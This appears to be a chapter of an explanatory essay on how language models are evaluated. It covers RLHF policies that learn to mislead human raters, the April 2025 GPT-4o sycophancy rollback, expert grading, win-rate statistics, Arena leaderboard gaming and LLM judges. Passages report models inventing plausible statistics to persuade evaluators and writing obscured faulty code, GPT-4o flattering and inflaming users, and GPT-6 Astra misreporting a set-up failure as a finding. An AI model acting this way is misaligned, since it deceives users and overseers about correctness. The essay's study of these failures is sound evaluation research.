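In all these cases the raters were already biased. Training can make the problem worse, because a policy that learns from human judgements can learn to do whatever sways the raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with answer keys so that they could measure approval and correctness separately.

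The first task used QuALITY, which has reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. The team hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to decide within three minutes which answer was correct. They could see the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read it. In the second task, the policy wrote short programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an output came from the starting model or from the policy after RLHF.

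Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering policy in two ways, each with a different reward model. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Students in a pilot had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the team rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest of the benchmark's roughly 34 tests per problem. This crude reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

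RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but in a sample of 250 questions per task, it changed the evaluators' verdicts a good deal. In the table, a false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator accepted, counted only on questions that both the starting model and the trained policy got wrong.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
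|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% was higher than the 50% expected from guessing between two verdicts, so the arguments must have been leading them towards the wrong one.

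In the three settings, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after RLHF than before, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Reduced effort does not explain it either. On the reading task, evaluators used their full three minutes with both models, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The outputs suggest why the evaluators made mistakes. The starting model often began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. After RLHF, its arguments stayed consistent, and the invented evidence included plausible statistics, which one evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. After RLHF, the model's faulty programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on running tests. Some wrong programs passed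 all three to five tests that a student had written. In one pair of faulty programs, the evaluator accepted only the one written after RLHF, although it passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the starting model's program passed 58.3%.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on the answer key. Those policies became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people much less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem, and that reinforcement learning alone would not have.

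### Was the training realistic?

The paper became influential because it claimed to show this happening under ordinary training, without anyone trying to produce a misleading model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that claim. When they reran the code, intending to build on the work, their trained policy picked the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

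The cause appeared to be missing information. The code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether the shortened passages still held enough information to answer the question, and it rated 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as insufficient. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. Under these conditions, the policy can't learn to answer correctly and can raise its score only by becoming more persuasive. Flat accuracy was therefore close to inevitable, though it had looked like a finding about RLHF.

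The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, had the policy reason before answering, and gave the reward model a more detailed prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas the original policy's accuracy had stayed near 50%.

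Chandna and colleagues' explanation of why the original result disappeared is less secure. They attribute the misleading behaviour in this setting entirely to the missing text, and they define that behaviour as accuracy falling as the reward rises. But when they removed the passages again and kept the other two changes, the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed near chance and still didn't fall. The full passage clearly accounts for the gain in accuracy, but either the newer model or the new prompts had already removed the fall, and they lacked the resources for the further runs that would have shown which. Their definition is also narrower than the original claim, which was that approval rises while correctness fails to improve, so a run with flat accuracy could still fit the original claim.

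They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would have found the improved policy's remaining mistakes more convincing than before. They found a milder version of the same fault on the programming task. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense, unreadable style that confused the students, but they did not retrain a model to check.

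In a reply that the critics published in full, the original team defends the flaws as part of the design. They wanted to simulate supervision by people who cannot check everything, and they withheld the passage from the reward model because real evaluators don't have time to read long articles. They never prompted the policy to deceive or rewarded deception as such. They add that popular training software often truncates texts, so companies with smaller computing budgets than the leading developers may well have the same problem.

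The defence is reasonable for the reward model, since many real judges know less than they would need to. It is weaker for the policy, because a developer who wanted correct answers would not hide the passage from the model answering the questions. The critics point out that the paper never mentioned doing so. Chandna and colleagues did not challenge the human measurements, so those still stand. After the policy's training, people with the full passage accepted wrong answers more often, and so did programmers who could run the code. It is now uncertain how often ordinary RLHF produces such a policy, and how strong the effect would be. The danger seems greatest when the policy can't find the correct answers and its evaluators can't check the ones it gives, which could be true of tasks at the limit of any model's ability.

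### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

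The update combined several changes, including the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment isolating the effect of the buttons, though it said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

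Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gave some users the new version while others kept the old one, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for some time, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the automated tests and the A/B test, despite the expert testers' unease.

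The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the company could clearly see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The A/B test could not have been much of a check on the new reward. The policy was trained to collect thumbs-up votes, and the test counted those same votes, along with thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users tend to approve of flattery, the reward and the test would both have missed the problem. Users also vote when they read an answer, before bad advice about a job or a marriage does its damage.

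One could object that the users were not wrong, since they liked the model and there is no correct answer for tone. OpenAI judged the update against its Model Spec, a published document that describes how it wants its models to behave and discourages sycophancy, so "worse" here partly means worse by the company's standard. The objection has some force when a model merely flatters, but much less when it reinforces a distressed person's fears, since that person might well reject such answers on reflection.

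OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

OpenAI did begin to publish a measure of sycophancy. Its system card for GPT-5, the safety report released with the model in August 2025, gave GPT-4o a score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. This was not the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had withdrawn earlier, and people may have missed it for good reasons as well as bad ones. Still, a developer that judged progress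 only by what those users wanted would have kept the more sycophantic model.

### How far does expert grading help?

The evaluators in these cases were short of time, knowledge or both. An obvious remedy is to have experts grade real work at their own pace, and OpenAI's GDPval comes close to this. Its experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts about 66% of the time.

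The five-point gap in agreement understates the difference in error rates. If errors were random, 71% agreement would mean that each expert is wrong about 18% of the time. A grader that matches such experts 66% of the time would be wrong about 25% of the time, making over 40% more errors. If the grader's errors are systematic, running it on more tasks will not remove them. Experts also have their own tastes. OpenAI noted that Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on aesthetics, such as the layout of documents and slides, while GPT-5 did well on accuracy. Layout is a legitimate part of professional work, so preferring the better-looking document is not necessarily a bias, but an expert in a hurry could give layout too much weight.

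Graders can keep polish from outweighing accuracy by treating some errors as disqualifying. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, whose main measure gives no credit to work that contains a serious factual mistake, such as a citation the model made up. This still depends on the grader noticing the mistake.

Software allows a direct comparison between automatic checks and expert judgement. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to add to the projects without changes. Typical faults included poor documentation and too few new tests. For a larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged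 into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review AI-written solutions to a popular coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. METR adjusted this figure because maintainers also rejected some human-written code that their projects had already accepted.

These results concern older models, and a maintainer's objection to style is less serious than a bug, but they show that a rising pass rate can exaggerate progress towards usable work. Wen and colleagues' students accepted code that failed the full tests, whereas here the code passed the tests and experts found faults that the tests did not cover. A careful evaluation of code therefore needs both thorough tests and expert review.

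Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave current models tasks that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against a rubric of what Epoch would expect from an employee. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work they produced, and the criteria they met may have been the easier ones.

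One of the failures would have been easy to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' capabilities. A rater with three minutes would probably have taken this for an interesting result, but someone who knew how to run such an experiment saw that the set-up was wrong.

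Hong's follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), covered six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two newest leaders, roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but when graded by hand they averaged 82% and 65% respectively. Astra's average was the same as its predecessor's in October, although OpenAI reported a gain of 6.2 points over that predecessor on GDPval v2, its internal test of longer professional projects. This is a reason to doubt that a gain on one developer's test will carry over to another organisation's tasks. It doesn't prove that the model had not improved on the kind of work Epoch does, because the two measures cover different work and the two Epoch rounds may not have been identical.

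Some users' reactions agree with Epoch's grades. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), reports that most of the feedback he saw on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative despite its high scores, and suspects that the model is good at producing what an AI grader will reward. This is one writer's impression, and some of the complaints may be about how pleasant the model is to use, since OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". Still, the negative reaction to Astra is roughly the reverse of the GPT-4o case, where users in a trial liked a model that had also passed the automated tests.

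Hand grading is hard to scale. Epoch's October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Completely failing one task instead of completely succeeding therefore lowers a model's average by about nine points, so two tasks could account for a gap of 17. The grades also reflect one organisation's standards, including its house style for charts and its idea of a good research plan.

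## What does a win rate against a reference model measure?

Epoch graded each piece of work against a fixed standard. Most developers ask their evaluators the easier question of whether the new model's answer to a prompt is better than a fixed reference model's answer. The resulting win rate is calculated the same way whether the evaluator is a person, an LLM judge or a reward model.

### Ties, intervals and sample sizes

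A developer can report any of four numbers based on the shares of wins (W), ties (T) and losses (L). The last column gives each number for the human verdicts on Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT, which were 36% wins, 31.5% ties and 32.5% losses.

| Rule | Formula | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Count wins only | W | 36% |
| Count a tie as half a win | W + T/2 | 51.75% |
| Drop ties | W / (W + L) | 52.6% |
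| Count a tie as a win (the "non-loss rate") | W + T | 67.5% |

When there are ties, a model that wins as often as it loses has a 50% win rate only if the developer drops the ties or counts each as half a win. These two rules can give very different numbers. With 6% wins, 90% ties and 4% losses, the win rate is 51% if each tie counts as half a win and 60% if ties are dropped. The 60% correctly measures how often evaluators prefer the new model when they have a preference, but a reader could easily miss that 90% of comparisons were ties.

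Any win rate also carries sampling error. If each verdict on Llama 2-Chat is scored as 1, ½ or 0, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.41. If the 4,000 prompts are independent, the standard error is 0.41/√4,000, or 0.65 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about ±1.3 points, or 50.5% to 53.0%. Dropping ties leaves 2,740 comparisons and an interval of about ±1.9 points. Either way, the lead is probably real, though small. The interval accounts only for chance in which prompts were sampled, not for errors that the raters share, and it is too narrow if many of the prompts are variants of one another.

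The same arithmetic tells a developer how many comparisons to collect. Suppose there are no ties, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a lead with the usual two-sided 5% test. If d is the distance of the win rate from 50%, the number needed is roughly

n ≈ 1.96 / d²

It takes about 4,900 comparisons to tell a measured win rate of 52% from 50%, about 780 for 55% and about 190 for 60%. With raters who agree 73% of the time, detecting a true lead of the same size takes about twice as many. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) analyses the AlpacaEval benchmark, which has 805 prompts. That is about enough to detect a measured win rate of 55%, but the win rate between successive versions of a model may well be closer to 50%.

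### From win rates to Elo points

Developers often convert win rates to Elo points, the chess unit, because differences in Elo can be added. If a model has a win rate of p against another, its lead in points is

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A win rate of 52% corresponds to a lead of 14 Elo points, 55% to 35, 60% to 70, 75% to 191 and 90% to 382. The lead also depends on how ties are counted. Llama 2-Chat led ChatGPT by 12 points when each tie counted as half a win and by 18 when ties were excluded. Converting its non-loss rate, which counts ties as wins, would give 127.

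If A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 70, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A leads C by 140, which is a win rate of 69%. The actual win rate of A against C may not match this prediction.

### What the number leaves out

A slightly clearer sentence and a correct diagnosis each count as one win. If a new version is slightly tidier on 60 prompts out of 100 and much worse on the other 40, its win rate is 60%, even when the raters make no mistakes.

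Rare failures hardly affect a win rate. If a new version gives dangerous medical advice on one prompt in 200, and would otherwise have won all those comparisons, its win rate falls by half a percentage point, well within the sampling error of about ±3.5 points on 805 prompts. A developer who cares about such failures has to count them separately.

A win rate also depends on the mix of prompts. A model that wins 65% of writing prompts and 40% of coding prompts has a win rate of 60% on a set with four writing prompts to every coding prompt, and 45% if the proportions are reversed. Llama 2-Chat's 51.75% does not measure coding or reasoning, because Meta left them out of its prompts.

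A win rate also can't show whether either answer was any good, since two terrible answers can tie just as two excellent ones can. Evaluators can ask raters about absolute quality too, but raters' standards change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, the website where users compare two anonymous models. They included only pairs of models that had not changed, such as dated versions of GPT-4. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad.

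The share of "both are bad" votes averaged about 17% over the whole period and, for the same pair of models, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change. The same voters became harsher over time, as far as internet addresses could identify them, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. The data contain no prompt text, so Chen and colleagues' controls for language and difficulty may have missed a shift toward harder questions. But harder questions would probably also have changed how often the stronger model won.

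A satisfaction score can fall while the model stays the same, whereas a win rate against an unchanged reference model is fairly stable. This is a good argument for using relative measures to compare versions over time. Chen and colleagues found that absolute verdicts can be corrected with votes on other unchanged models from the same month. The correction cut the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

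### Which reference model?

A win rate depends on both models, so changing the reference model can change it a great deal. Progress is also hard to see when the reference model is so weak or so strong that one side nearly always wins. Suppose one version beats a weak reference model on 97% of prompts and the next version beats it on 98%. In Elo terms the second version has gained about 72 points, which is equivalent to beating the first on 60% of prompts in a direct comparison. With 750 prompts, the rise from 97% to 98% is only about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be luck, while a direct win rate of 60% would be more than five standard errors from an even contest.

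*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of reference model affects rankings. Five LLM judges compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests and creative writing, for about 866,000 comparisons in all. The team then ranked the models again using only their results against a single reference model, and repeated this with each of the 22 as the reference.

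With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference model was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model. Its ranking put about 98% of model pairs in the same order as the full set of comparisons (a Kendall's tau of 0.957). The worst was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with about 91% (0.818). Agreement with human votes on Chatbot Arena was 79% for the best reference model, Qwen3 32B, and 66% for o3. These figures are lower partly because Arena's voters write their own prompts and judge differently from DeepSeek-V3, but that applies equally to every reference model.

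As a reference model, o3 did badly because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which all the other models lose can't help to rank them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the two models get different verdicts against the reference model. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference model. The highest share was 61%, with o3 Mini.

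They calculate that an evaluator needs 617 informative prompts to show that one model does better than another on 55% of them. (The 780 given earlier is higher because it assumes a two-sided test.) Getting 617 informative prompts takes between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts in total, depending on the reference model, and Arena-Hard has 750. If the evaluator uses the judge's rating of how much better an answer was, as well as which was better, the typical total falls from 1,143 to about 930.

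They advise comparing models directly when there are only two or three, or when there is a natural rival. For a developer who says that a new version improves on the last one, the natural rival is the last version. A win rate against a third model tests that claim indirectly and wastes many of the comparisons. A leaderboard with dozens of models may need a reference model, in which case its maintainers should pick one of middling quality and report how many prompts were informative.

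### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Comparing each version only with the previous one also has a weakness, because it can show an improvement at every step even when the last version loses to the first. A developer might release model C, then B, then A, and test them on three kinds of prompt in equal numbers. From best to worst, the models rank A, B, C on the first kind, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. B beats C on two thirds of all prompts and A beats B on two thirds, so the developer would announce two improvements in a row, but C also beats A on two thirds. This can happen even when every verdict is correct and no rater contradicts themselves.

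LLM judges add further cycles, even on a single prompt, by preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two judges compare four sets of three models on AlpacaEval's prompts. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the three models were similar in strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each comparison. The cycles arose partly because the judges' choices depended on which answer they read first, but some remained after Xu and colleagues allowed for this.

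Most of these inconsistencies cancelled out over the whole prompt set. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no full cycle in the overall win rates when the judge saw each pair in both orders. But the sizes of the win rates didn't fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the ranking changed with the reference model, for example between Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus. Comparing every model with every other and calculating Bradley-Terry scores from all the results gave a ranking slightly closer to the human one on Chatbot Arena (a Kendall correlation of 86.3%, up from 82.1%).

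So complete reversals between models seem to be rare, at least among these fairly old models and with a decent judge. A developer can guard against them with little extra work by keeping two or three older versions and comparing each new one with all of them.

### Adjusting for length and style

A model can also raise its win rate by writing more. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo is both the reference model and the judge. Dubois and colleagues added one sentence about length to its prompt and compared the resulting answers with its ordinary ones. It won 22.9% of the time when told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible, a difference of more than 300 Elo points.

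Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers model m to the reference model b on prompt x. The first term is the general difference in strength between the two models. In the second, Δ is the difference in length between the answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the size of the length effect for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer ten times longer gets little more credit than one three times longer. The last term accounts for how hard the prompt is for the reference model (γ_x), because difficulty may affect the two models differently. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities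 over all prompts.

After this adjustment, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the reference model's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places in the ranking. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models an improvement of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

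A developer could game the adjustment too. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the reference model's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Limiting the size of the length effect lowered the prediction to 12.2%, still too high at more than three times the raw rate.

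Chatbot Arena introduced a similar correction for human votes in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the regression that produces the ratings: differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. They divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 words against 40 counts for much more than 500 against 520. Length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The site later tried the same approach with emojis and emotional tone, in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

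The main objection to correcting for length is that length is sometimes a merit. A worked solution is longer than a bare answer and often more useful, and if voters prefer it for its content, the regression will attribute part of that preference to length and remove it. Li and colleagues give almost this example and concede that their analysis can't separate the effects of length and content. Dubois and colleagues call equal length a simplifying assumption. Settling the matter would require varying length at random while keeping the content fixed, which is hard because a longer answer usually contains more.

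I would want both numbers. The raw win rate is the better estimate of which answer evaluators would pick. The adjusted rate is more useful for checking a claim of progress, because a developer can make a model wordier without making it more capable. If a new version's lead disappears after the adjustment, its answers may still be better, but the developer needs other evidence of that.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

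Chatbot Arena, now a company called Arena, is the largest source of human win rates. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original research project. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes before the site reveals the models' names. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, and Arena now reports more than 82 million.

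Arena has no single reference model. It fits one Bradley-Terry score per model to all the votes at once, choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Because it shows some pairs more often than others, it weights each vote in inverse proportion to the pair's chance of appearing. In the original design, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lay above its own. Arena now ranks models by score and also publishes the range of ranks that the intervals allow.

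That range deserves more attention than the rank. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, gives the text leaderboard for 16 to 22 November 2026. Google had the top two models, Gemini 4 Carbon with 1527 points (±10) and Gemini 4 Argon with 1520 (±5). Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1501 (±4). A 7-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51%, and a 26-point lead to less than 54%, so a user comparing the first- and tenth-ranked models would prefer the tenth almost half the time.

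The text leaderboard also seems to miss some real differences between models. Claude Fable 5.2 did best when Epoch graded real work by hand, but it was seventh on the text leaderboard with 1503 points, level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. Fable 5.2 was first on Arena's separate leaderboard for web development. One likely explanation is that both models handle most ordinary chat requests well, so votes on those requests depend largely on taste.

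When the top scores on a leaderboard are close, deleting a handful of votes can change the order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) calls a leaderboard robust at a given level if deleting that fraction of the votes cannot change its top places. To test this, the researchers estimate which votes most affect a close pair of models, delete them, recalculate the scores and check whether the order changes.

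This is a worst case, since the researchers choose which votes to delete, and deleting votes at random would have far less effect. Such fragility is also to be expected when two models are nearly tied. By a rough calculation, deleting about a hundred of Gemini 4 Carbon's wins would have moved it out of first place in November, when the top ten models had about 290,000 votes between them. The fragility matters most to people who care about being first, and developers do advertise first place. A small number of dishonest votes could also decide which model ranks first.

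### Private tests and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of giving a few large companies an unfair advantage in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. They examined data on about two million votes and found that companies could test several versions of a model anonymously and then publish only one. In early 2025, before the release of Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main site and Google tested 10. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

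Picking the best of several scores biases the result upward, even when the versions are identical. If each score has a 95% interval of ±20 points, the highest of ten identical models will score about 15 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues entered two copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

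Arena replied that the two copies' intervals overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism that a company able to choose between noisy scores will choose the lucky one. Arena's better argument is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and the new votes pull an inflated score back down. It calculated a gain of about 11 points from choosing among 50 private versions with 3,000 votes each. This is plausible. I get about 14 using the intervals in the November 2026 table.

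Singh and colleagues' own estimate of the gain is less convincing. It comes from a simulation. In one place the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and in another about 50 points from twenty. Arena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers chose the amount of variation themselves.

When versions really do differ, though, fresh votes won't remove the advantage, because the chosen version is the one that Arena's voters like best. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on how well those votes represent quality in general. The programmer Simon Willison made the further point that hiding the other versions' scores deprives everyone else of useful information about how well a company is doing.

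The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* described anonymous tests of unreleased models, and Arena says it published its rules in March 2024. But Arena did not promise to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions until its reply. A small laboratory could reasonably have read the old policy without realising that it could enter ten versions.

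A second complaint was about data, because developers who serve their own models to the site can see the prompts that users send them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. They then trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on an earlier version of Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. That objection is fair, but the prompts come from Arena's users, and a gain mainly on prompts of that kind looks more like practice for the test than general improvement.

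Arena also disputed the paper's figures on open models, putting their share of the site at 40.9% rather than 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The paper puts models with fully open code and data at 8.9% and models with only public weights at another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

### The Llama 4 episode

If a developer chooses a model specifically for Arena, its score may not reflect the performance of the model released to the public. In April 2025 Meta publicised a high Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the model tested was an experimental version that people could not download. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the site. The public version did much worse,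 according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

Voters presumably did prefer the experimental version's answers. But the score belonged to a model that customers couldn't use and that Meta had tuned to the measure. The gap between the two versions reflects both problems, so it doesn't show whether the experimental version would have been worse at useful work, or by how much.

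### Arena in 2026

Arena has since changed its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy in force from 30 April, limits the leaderboard to models that the public can use or will be able to use within two weeks. If the released model differs from the early version Arena tested, the developer loses its place on the leaderboard until Arena has tested the released one. A developer can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun. If a model's votes date from before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes, which deals with the lucky scores. The policy also promises a public list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had also asked for.

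Arena still lets developers test several unreleased versions, withdraw any of them and receive the results privately. It has not adopted Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, which was to publish every score. So a company can still select for whatever Arena's voters like, and outsiders can't see how many versions it tried.

The votes have also changed. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since 12 May the ratings have included votes from people who came to chat with one model. In a tenth of those sessions, the site turns the conversation into a comparison between two models chosen at random. These prompts are longer and harder and involve more coding, and only votes that pick a winner count. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if another model from the same company, or the model itself, had written the earlier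 part of the conversation. It added a term for each bias to the regression, as it had done for style. These corrections seem sensible, but ratings from before and after the change come from somewhat different prompts and voters, so a small difference between them is poor evidence that a model has improved.

Other leaderboards on the site no longer depend only on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June, ranks models on long tasks by what happens during real sessions, such as whether users download the files or have to repeat a correction. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which counts unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished work. A win rate would largely miss failures like these because they are rare and users may not notice them.

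Arena also now has a financial interest in the developers it ranks. LMArena (2026), as the company then called itself, announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and that it earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses. It named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. This isn't evidence that Arena favours them. Arena has published the code that calculates its ratings, but outsiders can less easily check which private versions of models it tested.

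According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), its AutoEvals product has ranked models since 30 July using reward models based on millions of users' votes. This is much faster than waiting for people to vote, but the ranking is a prediction of how they would vote. A developer that trains its own reward model on Arena's votes could reward the same mistakes as AutoEvals, and its language models would then rise in that ranking without people liking them any better.

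## How well do language model judges stand in for human raters?

Arena's AutoEvals uses reward models trained on votes. Many developers use the simpler method of prompting a general-purpose language model to act as the judge. This method needs no training data, and the judge can give reasons for its choices. How well its verdicts can replace human ones depends partly on what the developer wants to know, because a judge can be wrong about many individual answers and still rank models correctly.

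### How an LLM judge works

The judge receives a prompt containing the user's request, one or more answers, and instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks one or calls a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score, for example out of ten. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also includes a correct answer. Single-answer grading takes less work when there are many models, since comparing 20 models in pairs means 190 match-ups. But scores can miss small differences between answers, and they may shift when the developer changes the judge.

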